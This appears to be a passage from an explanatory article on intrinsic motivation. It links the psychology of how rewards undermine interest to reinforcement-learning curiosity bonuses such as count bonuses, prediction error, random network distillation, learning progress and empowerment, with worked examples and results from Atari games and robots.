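In Lehtivuori's analysis, unexpected rewards (−0.04) and rewards that didn't depend on doing the task (0.10, not significant) had almost no effect on free choice, as cognitive evaluation theory predicts. An average across all rewards hides this pattern because praise and payment have opposite effects.

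The dispute continued after 1999. Ryan and colleagues write that nobody seriously challenged the reanalysis, but Lehtivuori cites a 2001 meta-analysis by Cameron and others that reached substantially different conclusions. Lehtivuori's own analysis includes only published articles, so it may exaggerate the effect if journals have preferred studies that found one.

The gap between what people do and what they report is harder to explain. People who were rewarded for performing well later spent less free time on the task than unrewarded people, yet said they found it slightly more interesting. Perhaps free-choice time also reflects something besides interest, such as disappointment that the money has gone. Or perhaps people who earned a reward remember the task fondly without wanting to do more of it. Either way, there is better evidence that rewards change behaviour than that they reduce enjoyment.

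Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker still. Across 42 samples of employees, Lehtivuori found no reliable correlation between performance pay and intrinsic motivation at work (*r* = 0.05), and the results varied widely. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.10) where employees experienced the pay as more controlling than informative. But the employees were still receiving the pay, so the studies could not show what happens to motivation when it stops.

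Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford's 2014 meta-analysis of 183 studies examined how well intrinsic motivation predicts performance when there are incentives. It still predicted performance, though less strongly when the incentives depended directly on performing well. Intrinsic motivation predicted the quality of people's work better than incentives did, while incentives were the better predictor of quantity. So an employer could see output rise under a bonus scheme and still find that people do less of the work unprompted once the scheme ends.

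Economists call a related effect crowding out. Chao found in 2017 that offering donors a thank-you gift could make them less likely to give. FORRT's *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one successful replication, by Holzmeister and colleagues in 2024. This result is stronger in one way, because the incentive backfires while it is still on offer, but it doesn't test whether a drop lasts after the incentive ends.

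### A stopwatch game in a brain scanner

Kou Murayama and three colleagues looked for the effect in the brain in 2010. Two groups of 14 volunteers played a game that people tend to enjoy, in which they tried to stop a stopwatch at exactly five seconds. In the first session, one group expected money for each success. The other group expected nothing and received a comparable sum as a surprise at the end. Before the second session, both groups learned that they would not be paid for performance. After each session in the scanner, the volunteers had free time in which they could keep playing.

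The group that had played for money played less in its free time. The researchers also measured activity in the striatum and midbrain, which are part of the brain's reward network. In the first session, both groups showed more activity there after a success than after a failure, so succeeding was rewarding even without pay. This difference was larger in the group playing for money. In the second session, it was smaller in that group than in the other, and the people with the smallest differences tended to play least in their free time.

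If the brain simply added a payment signal to a fixed signal for enjoying the game, the two groups should have responded equally once the payment stopped. Instead, the response fell lower in the group that had played for money. Ryan and colleagues take this as support for self-determination theory. The result is evidence against simple addition, but the scans don't show why the response fell. It could have been a loss of autonomy or disappointment that the money had stopped.

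### Why simple addition gives extinction

A weighted sum is a common way to combine the two kinds of reward, according to *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). To see what it predicts, suppose an agent can choose between an activity with an intrinsic value of 0.3 and an alternative worth 0.2. Payment adds 1 to the activity. The agent keeps an estimate, *V*, of what the activity is worth, and after each try it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward, *r*, that it has just received:

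$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

The learning rate α (alpha) is a number between 0 and 1. After a long paid period, *V* has settled at 1.3. Then the payment stops, and each try yields only 0.3. Every unpaid try closes a fraction α of the remaining gap, so after *n* of them the estimate is

$$V_n = 0.3 + (1-\alpha)^n$$

With α at 0.2, the estimate is 1.1 after one unpaid try, 0.63 after five, 0.41 after ten and 0.31 after twenty. It approaches 0.3 but never drops below it, because (1−α)ⁿ is always positive. An identical agent that was never paid would hold an estimate of 0.3 throughout. So the paid agent values the activity at least as much as the unpaid one at every point, and neither has reason to switch to the alternative. A shorter paid period would only lower the starting point. The agent shows extinction without undermining, as the behaviourists expected of Deci's students.

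Addition is only part of the reason. The calculation also assumes that the activity is still worth 0.3 when the payment stops, whatever happened in the meantime, and that the agent still compares it with the alternative in the same way. Either assumption can be false for a reward-maximising agent.

### What could produce a real drop

One possibility is that the agent learns something from the offer itself. In a 2003 model by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, the person offering a reward knows more than the agent about the task, such as how unpleasant it is. Since people tend to offer more for unpleasant jobs, a generous offer is evidence that the task is unpleasant.

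Suppose half of the activities of a certain kind are good, worth 0.5 to the agent, and half are bad, worth 0.1, so an untried one is worth 0.3 on average. Employers offer payment for 80% of the bad ones but only 20% of the good ones. An agent that receives an offer should therefore put the chance that the activity is good at 20%, which lowers its expected value to 0.18. The agent does the activity while it receives a payment of 1, but once the payment stops, it prefers an alternative worth 0.2. Because it no longer does the activity, it may not find out whether its estimate was wrong.

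This explains the surprise certificates rather well, since a prize that nobody promised can't have been an inducement. Praise fits too, because it is good news about the person's ability. But Deci's students had already spent a whole session on the puzzles before they heard about money, so they could judge whether they liked them from experience, which is much better evidence than an offer of payment. Toddlers and monkeys are also unlikely to reason about an employer's private information. Lepper, Greene and Nisbett proposed a different inference, called overjustification, in which the children looked back at their own behaviour and concluded that they had been drawing for the certificate. That avoids the problem of the students' earlier experience, but it would still be a difficult inference for a toddler.

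Another possibility is that the agent judges rewards against what it has recently received. Leo Crespi reported in 1942 that rats switched from a large food reward to a small one ran more slowly than rats that had only ever had the small one. This kind of rescaling might produce undermining, but not if the agent subtracts the same recent average from both options, because both values then fall by the same amount and the activity still leads by 0.1.

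Dividing is different if the agent chooses with some randomness, as many reinforcement-learning agents do. Under a common rule, the probability of choosing the activity depends on the gap between the two values:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_{\text{activity}} - V_{\text{alternative}})/T}}$$

Here *T* sets how random the choices are. With *T* at 0.1 and a gap of 0.1, the agent chooses the activity 73% of the time. Suppose the payments have raised the agent's usual reward from 0.3 to 1.3, and it divides both values by the same factor, about 4.3, to compensate. The gap shrinks to 0.023, and the agent chooses the activity only 56% of the time. Free-choice engagement really does drop, although the agent still ranks the activity first.

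The drop could be larger if the agent compares the activity's reward with what it used to be, but makes no such comparison for the alternative. An agent that subtracts a fifth of the shortfall would value the activity at 0.3 − 0.2 × 1.0, or 0.1, well below the alternative. Murayama's scanner results look much like this. But the effect should fade as the agent gets used to the lower reward, and the nursery children were still drawing less a week or two later. Rescaling could explain that only if the children somehow kept comparing drawing with its old reward.

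The activity may also have become less interesting because the agent did more of it while the payment lasted. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) treats extrinsic reward as a fixed function of the environment that doesn't depend on the agent's past experience, but rewards for novelty do depend on that experience. Suppose the activity's intrinsic reward starts at 0.3 and shrinks by 2% with each try. An unpaid agent that tries it ten times has 0.245 left and carries on. A paid agent that tries it thirty times has 0.164 left and switches to the alternative once it learns that the payment has stopped.

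This agent adds the two rewards at every step, as in the standard formula, and still ends up less engaged than it would have been without the extrinsic reward. So adding the rewards rules out undermining only when the intrinsic reward is fixed. In the playroom agent described earlier, the intrinsic reward for pressing the light switch fades as the agent learns to predict the result. It would fade sooner if the agent also received an extrinsic reward for pressing the switch.

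Using up novelty doesn't explain the human results well, though. In Deci's first experiment, the paid students spent less than two minutes longer on the puzzles than the unpaid students during the second break, which is hardly enough to wear out their interest. The children who received a surprise certificate had also spent time drawing, but they didn't lose interest. Praise also gets people to do more of an activity without putting them off it afterwards.

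Experience can also increase intrinsic value. Bardach and Murayama (2025) describe how someone who starts learning for a reward may come to find the learning itself rewarding, which they call motivation transformation. They also warn that once this process sustains itself, further incentives may interfere with it. A fixed value of 0.3 can't represent this growth or interference.

Self-determination theory's own explanation is that expected payment makes people feel less like the origin of their actions. A programmer could imitate this by multiplying the 0.3 by a number that falls whenever a reward is controlling. If it fell to 0.5 and stayed there, the activity would be worth 0.15 and the agent would leave it. But the programmer would have built in the effect directly, and would still need a rule for telling controlling rewards from informative ones, which is the part of the theory that most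 needs working out.

The undermining effect counts against one model, in which intrinsic value is a constant and payment is a separate amount added to it. This model is common in reinforcement learning because it is convenient, but maximising reward doesn't require it. The effect therefore doesn't distinguish people from reward-maximising agents in general.

### Has anyone tested machines for it?

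Few computational models of the undermining effect have been published, and Lintunen and colleagues note that psychologists who study motivation make little use of computational models in general. Bénabou and Tirole's formal model describes what two strategic people infer from each other's choices, not how an agent learns from one trial to the next. There appears to be no published experiment in which an artificial agent is rewarded for an activity, the reward is removed, and the agent is then compared with one that was never rewarded for it.

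The closest work concerns language models. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash and all now well behind the best, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. Adding a line that promised a $1,000 reward for success raised the ratings. Given a choice between two tasks, the models also chose one more often when it came with the promise. The promise didn't reliably improve their work, but telling them that a task was meaningless made it worse.

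These results show that an offer of money affects what a language model chooses while the offer stands. Undermining would mean that, after the offer is withdrawn, the model chooses the task less often than a model that never saw the offer. A test would have to keep the withdrawn offer in the model's context, since each new conversation otherwise starts afresh. Even a clear drop would be hard to interpret, because the promised money is only a sentence in the prompt, with no actual reward signal, and the models have learned from human writing that includes many accounts of people losing interest in things they were once paid to do.

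Small reinforcement-learning agents would make a cleaner test. A researcher could train two copies of the playroom agent, give one an external reward for pressing the light switch, stop the reward, and count how often each copy returned to the switch. The rewarded copy should return less often, because it would have had more practice and the switch would surprise it less. The researcher could then rerun the test with both copies limited to the same number of presses before the rewards stopped. If the difference disappeared, the external reward had reduced later pressing only by giving the agent more practice.

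## How do rewards for novelty, prediction error and learning progress work?

Besides the playroom agent's fading reward for its light switch, researchers have built other rewards that change with experience. Some depend on how often the agent has been somewhere, some on how wrong its predictions are, and some on how fast those predictions are improving. In a simple maze, all of them would lead an agent towards places it doesn't know yet, but their effects would differ greatly if the maze also contained something no agent could learn to predict.

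### Counting visits

The simplest reward for novelty needs only a table with one number for each state, recording how many times the agent has been there. The bonus for visiting state *s* is

$$r_{\text{int}} = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

where *N*(*s*) is the number of visits and β is again a weight. With β at 1, the first visit earns 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1.

The bonus uses a square root because the uncertainty of an average over *N* observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. The bonus is therefore largest where the agent has the least evidence about what will happen. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, note that this gives counting an unusually firm mathematical basis. One algorithm that uses such a bonus has a proven limit on how far the agent can fall short of the best policy. A bonus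 that shrinks as fast as 1/*N* has no comparable guarantee, because the agent may stop exploring too soon.

Counting works badly in a video game, where exactly the same screen rarely appears twice and nearly every count is zero. Bellemare and colleagues replace the table with a density model, a program that gives every possible screen a probability based on the screens so far. Let ρ (rho) be the probability of a screen just before the agent sees it, and ρ′ its probability once the model has learned from seeing it. In a table of counts, one more sighting would add 1 to the screen's count and 1 to the total. The *pseudo-count* is the count that would produce the same change in probability:

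$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If one more sighting raises a screen's probability from 0.10 to 0.11, the pseudo-count is 8.9, as if the agent had seen it about nine times. If the probability instead doubles from 0.01 to 0.02, the pseudo-count is only about 1. A screen the agent has never seen can still have a pseudo-count above zero if it resembles familiar ones.

Bellemare and colleagues tested the pseudo-count on *Freeway*, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and then grew roughly in proportion to the real number of crossings, though it stayed much smaller.

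### Predicting what happens next

An agent can instead earn reward for being wrong about what happens next, as Schmidhuber's 1990 agents did. It then has to store a forward model, which predicts the next observation from the current one and the chosen action. In a video game, measuring the error by comparing predicted pixels with actual ones rewards the agent for failing to predict irrelevant detail. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No practical model can predict where every leaf will be, so the agent would keep earning reward for watching them, even though they don't affect it.

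Pathak and colleagues' agent predicts a summary of the screen, and it learns a summary that omits things like the leaves. It does this in four steps:

1. An encoder turns the screens before and after an action into two lists of numbers, φ(*s*ₜ) and φ(*s*ₜ₊₁), called features.
2. An inverse model uses both lists to work out which action the agent took. Training this model also trains the encoder to keep whatever helps to identify the action.
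3. A forward model uses φ(*s*ₜ) and the action to predict φ(*s*ₜ₊₁).
4. The agent receives the error of that prediction as its reward:

$$r_{\text{int}} = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\lVert \hat\varphi(s_{t+1}) - \varphi(s_{t+1}) \big\rVert^2$$

The double bars and the square give the squared distance between the predicted and actual features, and η (eta) scales the reward. The agent has to store the encoder and both models as well as its policy.

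The leaves don't help to show whether the agent stepped left or right, so training doesn't push the encoder to keep them, and they produce no reward. But the encoder may discard too much. Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to include things that the agent can't control but that can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else. The inverse model needs information about the car only if it helps to identify the agent's own action. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) mentions this as a possible weakness.

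### Predicting a random network

The same team's next method doesn't predict the future at all. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, give the agent two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation *x* into a list of numbers, *f*(*x*). The numbers mean nothing, but they are always the same for the same observation. The predictor network learns to reproduce them for the observations the agent meets, and the agent's reward is the remaining error:

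$$r_{\text{int}} = \big\lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \big\rVert^2$$

This measures novelty because neural networks tend to make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data. In a small test with handwritten digits, the researchers trained a predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of the other digit it had seen, the smaller its error was on new images of that digit.

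Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little experience, randomness in the thing to be predicted, a model that is too simple or lacks information, and a failure of training. Only the first indicates novelty. Random network distillation avoids errors due to randomness or an inadequate model, because its target network contains no randomness and the predictor could in principle copy it exactly.

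### Information gain and learning progress

An agent can be surprised without learning anything. Suppose a button either always turns a lamp on or always turns it off, and an agent considers both equally likely. The agent learns which is true by pressing the button once. If it instead repeatedly tosses a coin that it knows to be fair, each result is as hard to predict as the last, but the agent learns nothing new about the coin.

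Information gain measures this difference by comparing the agent's beliefs before and after an observation:

$$r_{\text{int}} = \sum_h P_{\text{after}}(h)\,\log_2 \frac{P_{\text{after}}(h)}{P_{\text{before}}(h)}$$

Here *h* runs over the hypotheses the agent is considering. The first press of the button raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 1 bit. Further presses gain nothing, and neither do any of the coin tosses. Schmidhuber used a reward of this kind in 1995. The agent has to store a probability for every hypothesis, and Bellemare and colleagues say the calculation is often impractical for complex models. They also prove that, under certain conditions, information gain is at most 1 divided by the pseudo-count, which links it to counting.

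Learning progress uses errors instead of beliefs. The reward is the fall in the agent's average prediction error:

$$r_{\text{int}} = \bar e_{\text{earlier}} - \bar e_{\text{recent}}$$

It is hard to decide which prediction errors to compare when measuring learning progress. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, describe a robot that tries to predict the movement of a leaf in the wind and then turns to a white wall. Its error drops sharply even though it hasn't learned anything.

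In one version of Schmidhuber's 1991 work, a second network learns to predict how much each experience will change the first network. The reward is the size of the predicted change. Random noise pushes the first network in one direction and then another, so the changes largely cancel out and the second network learns to predict little change from noise.

In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007), Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner describe a robot that stores all its experiences and sorts them into regions of similar situations and actions, splitting a region in two when it gets too full. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors, so the robot compares errors only from similar situations. Within a region, it averages roughly 25 errors at a time and compares the latest average with the one from 15 predictions earlier. The researchers estimated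 that about 34 days of experience would take up 230 megabytes.

Schmidhuber objects that this robot looks only one step ahead, so it will take a small reward now over a much larger one later. Oudeyer and colleagues chose that simplification to make the effects of the reward easier to interpret.

### Three activities and a noisy television

Suppose an agent can choose between a lamp, a toy keyboard and a screen showing random static. It has used the lamp 100 times and predicts it perfectly. It has never tried the keyboard, but it can learn which key makes which sound, and its prediction error there starts at 0.80 and halves with each visit. Its error on the static averages 0.50 however often it looks.

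| Reward | Activity | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 | Visit 4 | Visit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count bonus (β = 1) | Lamp | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| | Keyboard | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| | Static | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Prediction error | Lamp | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Keyboard | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| | Static | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
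| Learning progress | Lamp | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Keyboard | – | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| | Static | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent counts each activity as one state, the count bonus makes it divide its time evenly between the keyboard and the static, and it ignores the lamp until it has visited each of them about as often as the lamp. If it counts every picture separately, the static never repeats, so its bonus stays at 1.00 and the agent has no reason to do anything else. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), counting has reliably avoided this problem in small grid worlds, but it isn't feasible in many environments with very many distinct states.

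With the prediction-error reward, the agent tries the keyboard first. From the second visit, the static gives a larger reward, so the agent leaves the keyboard half learned and stays at the screen. More experience doesn't help, because the agent can't reduce its error in predicting the static. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

With the learning-progress reward, the agent keeps returning to the keyboard until it has almost nothing left to learn there. It can't measure progress until it has visited something twice, so it must sometimes try things at random. Single prediction errors on the static vary, so a fall from 0.6 to 0.4 would look like progress, even though a rise is just as likely next time. Oudeyer and colleagues therefore average over many predictions. A reward for information gain also leads the agent to the keyboard, though the agent gets a little reward from the static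 while it is still learning that the static is random.

For the other two methods, the effect of a noisy television depends on what it shows. Random network distillation works well when the television shows the same few pictures in random order, because the predictor soon learns them all. Real static is harder because every image is new. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested agents in a maze with a noisy television and found that plain random network distillation gave more reward for watching it than a version with an added memory did, and that the plain version's agent spent more of its actions on the television.

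Pathak and colleagues' features filter out static that the agent doesn't control. But if the agent has a remote control, a change of channel is evidence that it pressed the button, so training can lead the encoder to keep information about the picture. The forward model still can't predict which channel will come next.

Burda and colleagues built this situation in a maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching the last room. An agent with only this reward never found the goal, while agents with an added prediction-error bonus usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. Learning became drastically slower, but with long enough training the agents sometimes still reached the goal reliably, perhaps because they were also rewarded for reaching it.

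### Robots that follow learning progress

Oudeyer and colleagues first tested their method on a simulated robot with two wheels and a loudspeaker. The robot had to predict its distance from a toy, which reacted differently to three ranges of pitch in the robot's sounds. The robot was not given these ranges in advance. Sounds in one range made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance was easy to predict. Sounds in another made the toy stand still, so the distance depended on the robot's wheel speeds in a way the robot could learn. Sounds in the third made the toy move at random.

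For about the first 250 steps, the robot made all kinds of sounds. Then it concentrated on the sounds that made the toy jump to it, and once it could predict the result, it switched to the sounds that made the toy stand still. It rarely made the sounds that caused random movement. Across 100 repetitions, it learned the effect of its wheel speeds about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that acted at random. A robot that always chose the action with the largest expected error learned more slowly, because it kept choosing situations where it could learn nothing. This is fairly direct evidence for rewarding learning progress over prediction error, but the designers had built in the range of sounds that caused random movement.

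The second experiment used a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat. The dog couldn't walk, but it could turn its head, bite and swing a leg. Its sensors detected whether an object was in view, in its mouth or swinging in front of it. Most random actions had no effect on the toys.

In the run the researchers describe in detail, the dog first moved at random, then only looked around for a while. Next it bit and swung its leg in all directions, before concentrating on the toy it could bite and later on the toy it could hit. The researchers then built a simulation from the robot's recorded experiences and ran it 200 times. The simulated dog reached a period of repeatedly biting the right toy in every run, and of repeatedly hitting the right toy in 78% of runs. The full sequence, from looking to useless attempts to successful ones, appeared in 34%.

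Nobody had programmed the dog to bite or hit those toys, so the order of learning came from the reward and the surroundings together. But the dog had only a few kinds of action, and its surroundings were very simple, with toys that returned to rest after each action. As late as 2017, Pathak and colleagues wrote that there was no known feasible way to measure learning progress in settings like theirs, where the agent sees a stream of images. Prediction error took much less computation, which helps to explain why researchers kept using it even though it can draw agents toward noise.

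### Playing games without the score

In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments. These were 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a two-player version of *Pong*, two simulated robot tasks and two mazes. The agents never saw the score during training. The researchers removed the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the aim of the game. In *Breakout*, for example, an agent that only tries to stay alive will get a high score. Without the signal, dying only takes the agent back to the start, which it can already predict well.

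The curious agents scored higher than agents acting at random in 75% of the Atari games when they used Pathak and colleagues' features, and in 70% when they used features from a random network. One agent found 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.* with no reward from the game. Rallies in *Pong* grew so long when curious agents controlled both sides that the game software broke down.

Random play is a weak baseline, though, and in some games, such as *Atlantis*, the curious agents did worse than random. Burda and colleagues also point out that game designers try to keep players curious, so new things tend to appear as the player succeeds. In *Breakout*, hitting bricks creates patterns that are harder to predict, so a curious agent collects points as a by-product. The study therefore shows that novelty and success often go together in games, but the link might be weaker in places like an office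 or a kitchen.

### Montezuma's Revenge

*Montezuma's Revenge* was a standard test of exploration because its rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Its first level has 24 rooms full of traps. Most earlier agents scored close to zero, but by 2016 an agent that Bellemare and colleagues trained with a pseudo-count bonus regularly reached 15 rooms.

Random network distillation took this further in 2018. With no access to the score, it consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21. With the score as well, the best agent often found 22, and one run completed the level. Burda and colleagues compared their method with the same learning algorithm without a bonus, and with a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation:

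| Game | Random network distillation | No bonus | Next-observation error | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| *Venture* | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| *Private Eye* | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| *Solaris* | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| *Pitfall!* | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the bonus for next-observation error did more harm than good, and the agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The researchers had made the game repeat the previous action at random to stop agents from memorising a fixed route. An agent at the edge of a room therefore couldn't predict whether its next step would take it into the other one, which unintentionally created a noisy-television problem. The large-scale study, published earlier the same year, had reported no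 such problem in its games.

Part of the success came from how Burda and colleagues combined the two rewards. Their agent keeps one value function for the score and another for the bonus, and adds the two. The return for the score stops when a game ends, but the return for the bonus continues into the next game. An agent that lost all its future bonuses when a game ended might be too cautious to try a difficult jump. If the return for the score also continued, the agent could collect an easy early reward, die on purpose and start again.

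The bonus still didn't help with long plans. The first level has four keys and six doors, and opening a door uses up a key. The last room is behind two doors, so the player has to leave easier doors shut and save keys for later. The agent did this only occasionally, by luck. Once it had collected all the points it reliably could, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous situations still counted as unfamiliar because the agent had rarely survived long in them.

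### Later versions

Much later research has tried to fix faults in these methods. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) points out that random network distillation works only if the random network is suitably initialised, and that the bonus disappears once the predictor has learned enough, sometimes because it generalises to places the agent hasn't properly explored. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) keeps the basic design of a target and a predictor that Burda and colleagues introduced seven years earlier, but draws the target's outputs from a normal distribution instead of fixing them. This is meant to make the bonus more consistent, and it allows a mathematical analysis of how the bonus shrinks. The analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, which may not hold for states that look alike.

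A language model rewarded only for a correct final answer can face the same difficulty as an agent in *Montezuma's Revenge*, because it has nothing to learn from if it never produces a correct answer. A bonus for trying new approaches could help here too. But almost every long answer is a new string of words, so a bonus based on how often each exact answer has appeared would be at its maximum for nearly all of them. The designer would need a way to reward new lines of reasoning without rewarding rewordings or nonsense.

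### How close are these rewards to curiosity and interest?

Oudeyer and Kaplan base their definition of intrinsic motivation on Berlyne's collative variables, which are properties such as novelty and surprise that arise from comparing pieces of information. They define an activity as intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on these comparisons rather than on what the stimuli mean. Rewards based on counting correspond to Berlyne's novelty, and rewards based on prediction error correspond to his surprise.

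However, Berlyne thought that animals and people like intermediate levels best, whereas a count bonus or an error reward is highest at the extreme. A designer could reward errors near some preferred level instead, but Oudeyer and Kaplan point out that someone would have to choose the level, and the same one might not suit every activity. Learning progress needs no such setting to favour the keyboard over both the lamp and the static in the example above. Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes (2016), in *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning*, argue that it also improves on Berlyne's idea, because something can be moderately complex and still offer nothing to learn. Of these rewards, learning progress and information gain seem closest to what people call curiosity.

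Ryan and Deci use "intrinsic motivation" to mean more than curiosity, though the large-scale study cites them when it equates the two. None of these formulas represents enjoyment or autonomy. If someone steered the agent through the same experiences by remote control, it would get the same rewards. Because the formulas ignore what the stimuli mean, they also can't represent an interest in a particular subject. A birdwatcher on a slow morning doesn't usually start studying car number plates just because they offer faster progress. Rewards for control, or for reaching goals the agent sets itself, come closer to competence, but they leave out the same things.

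The rewards also differ from human interest in how they end. Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, notes that hunger returns some time after a meal, while a motivation based on gaining knowledge tends to "go away for good" once the agent has the knowledge, unless it forgets. This is often useful to engineers, because the bonus is a temporary aid that they don't have to phase out by hand.

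People, however, can keep enjoying things they mastered long ago. A pianist may play the same piece every evening for twenty years. If it is a difficult sonata, she may still be discovering details in it, but that is less plausible for a simple tune she has known since childhood. An agent rewarded only for learning progress would stop playing the tune once it had nothing more to learn from it, unless something else made it worth playing.

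## Do rewards for empowerment and skill capture the need for competence?

Someone tied to a chair by a window could learn to predict everything in the street without being able to change any of it. Conversely, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) point out in *Variational Intrinsic Control* that many reinforcement-learning agents control their surroundings well without a model of how those surroundings work.

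Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Functions and mechanisms of intrinsic motivations*, call a motivation knowledge-based if it depends on what a system knows, and competence-based if it depends on what the system can do. They argue that intrinsic motivation exists mainly to accumulate skills. They propose that animals use knowledge-based motivation to discover which skills they might acquire, and competence-based motivation to decide which one to practise. Rewards for prediction error are knowledge-based. Rewards for control and skill ought to come closer to self-determination theory's need for competence, but whether they do depends on what competence means.

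### Empowerment in bits

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for one measure that any animal or robot could use to decide which situations to prefer, whatever its body or task. Their examples of things that bring more options include the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group, the money in a person's bank account, and the number of legal moves open to a player of the board game Othello. They suggest that evolution would favor a general preference for having options, because death is too rare and too late a signal to teach a species what to do in every situation.

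Their measure, empowerment, borrows the idea of channel capacity from the theory of communication. The capacity of a telephone line is the most information that a listener can receive about what the speaker sent. For empowerment, the agent is at both ends of the line. It "sends" a sequence of actions and "receives" its own observation afterwards:

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A\,;O \mid s)$$

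Here *A* is a sequence of *n* actions starting from state *s*, and *O* is what the agent observes at the end. *I* is their mutual information, the number of bits *O* gives about which actions the agent took. Empowerment is the maximum of *I* over all possible ways of choosing among the sequences. An agent with a hundred possible actions that all lead to the same observation has zero empowerment, while an agent that can reliably bring about either of two observations has one bit.

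*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that when the outcome of every action is certain, the empowerment formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can reach. Suppose an agent on a grid can step in four directions or stay put, and observes only its own position. If it steps into a wall, it stays where it was.

| Starting place | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps |
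|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 squares, 2.32 bits | 13 squares, 3.70 bits | 61 squares, 5.93 bits |
| Corner of a large room | 3 squares, 1.58 bits | 6 squares, 2.58 bits | 21 squares, 4.39 bits |
| Locked room of four squares | 3 squares, 1.58 bits | 4 squares, 2.00 bits | 4 squares, 2.00 bits |
| Locked cell of one square | 1 square, 0 bits | 1 square, 0 bits | 1 square, 0 bits |

An agent that maximises empowerment would leave the corner for the open floor and avoid both locked rooms. But if it looked only one step ahead, the corner and the four-square room would seem equally good, so its preferences depend on the designer's choice of *n*.

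Actions add less to empowerment when their effects are unreliable. Suppose an agent can only step left or right, and ice sends it the wrong way one time in ten. Its empowerment is 0.53 bits instead of 1. If the ice sent it the wrong way half the time, its empowerment would be zero. The static on a noisy television traps agents rewarded for prediction error, but it adds nothing to empowerment because the agent's actions don't affect what the screen shows.

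The agent also has to perceive its influence. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv put a box on an open grid and calculated empowerment over five steps. Far from the box, empowerment was 5.93 bits. Near a box that the agent couldn't move, it fell as low as 5.86, because the box blocked some paths. Near a box that the agent could push, it rose as high as 7.79, because the agent could control the box's final position as well as its own. When they removed the pushable box from the agent's observations, the extra bits disappeared.

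Empowerment looks a lot like White's idea of competence as effective interaction with the environment. Unlike learning progress, it also doesn't fade as the agent keeps returning to a good position. But White's effectance is the satisfaction of having an effect, while empowerment measures only the effects an agent could have, so an agent next to the pushable box gets 7.79 bits even if it never touches the box.

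Salge and colleagues write that empowerment isn't designed to make an agent explore, and that an agent with many options has no reason to learn more about its surroundings, even if it knows little about them. They regard empowerment as a complement to curiosity. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that an agent maximising empowerment could stay in a fairly small area, as long as it could reach many states there. A child who spent all afternoon in the part of a playroom with the most options within reach would not seem to have a strong need for competence.

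### From options to skills

Counting reachable squares treats everything physically possible as an option, so even a beginner at the piano has the option of playing a Chopin étude. Gregor and colleagues object that an option is no use to an agent that can't learn how to take it, so they count only the options the agent knows how to use.

Gregor and colleagues also let the agent react as it goes along. The original calculation fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance, and they built a grid where this gives a badly misleading answer. In the grid, a narrow corridor leads to an open square laid out like a chessboard. On one colour the agent can safely move only left or right, and on the other only up or down. A wrong move sends it to a trap that it rarely escapes. Moves sometimes fail, so an agent following a fixed plan soon loses track of which colour it is on. By the original measure,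 the square therefore offers very little empowerment, and less the further ahead the agent plans, so an agent maximising that measure would stay in the corridor. But an agent that observes where it is can cross the square safely, and theirs learned to reach many parts of it.

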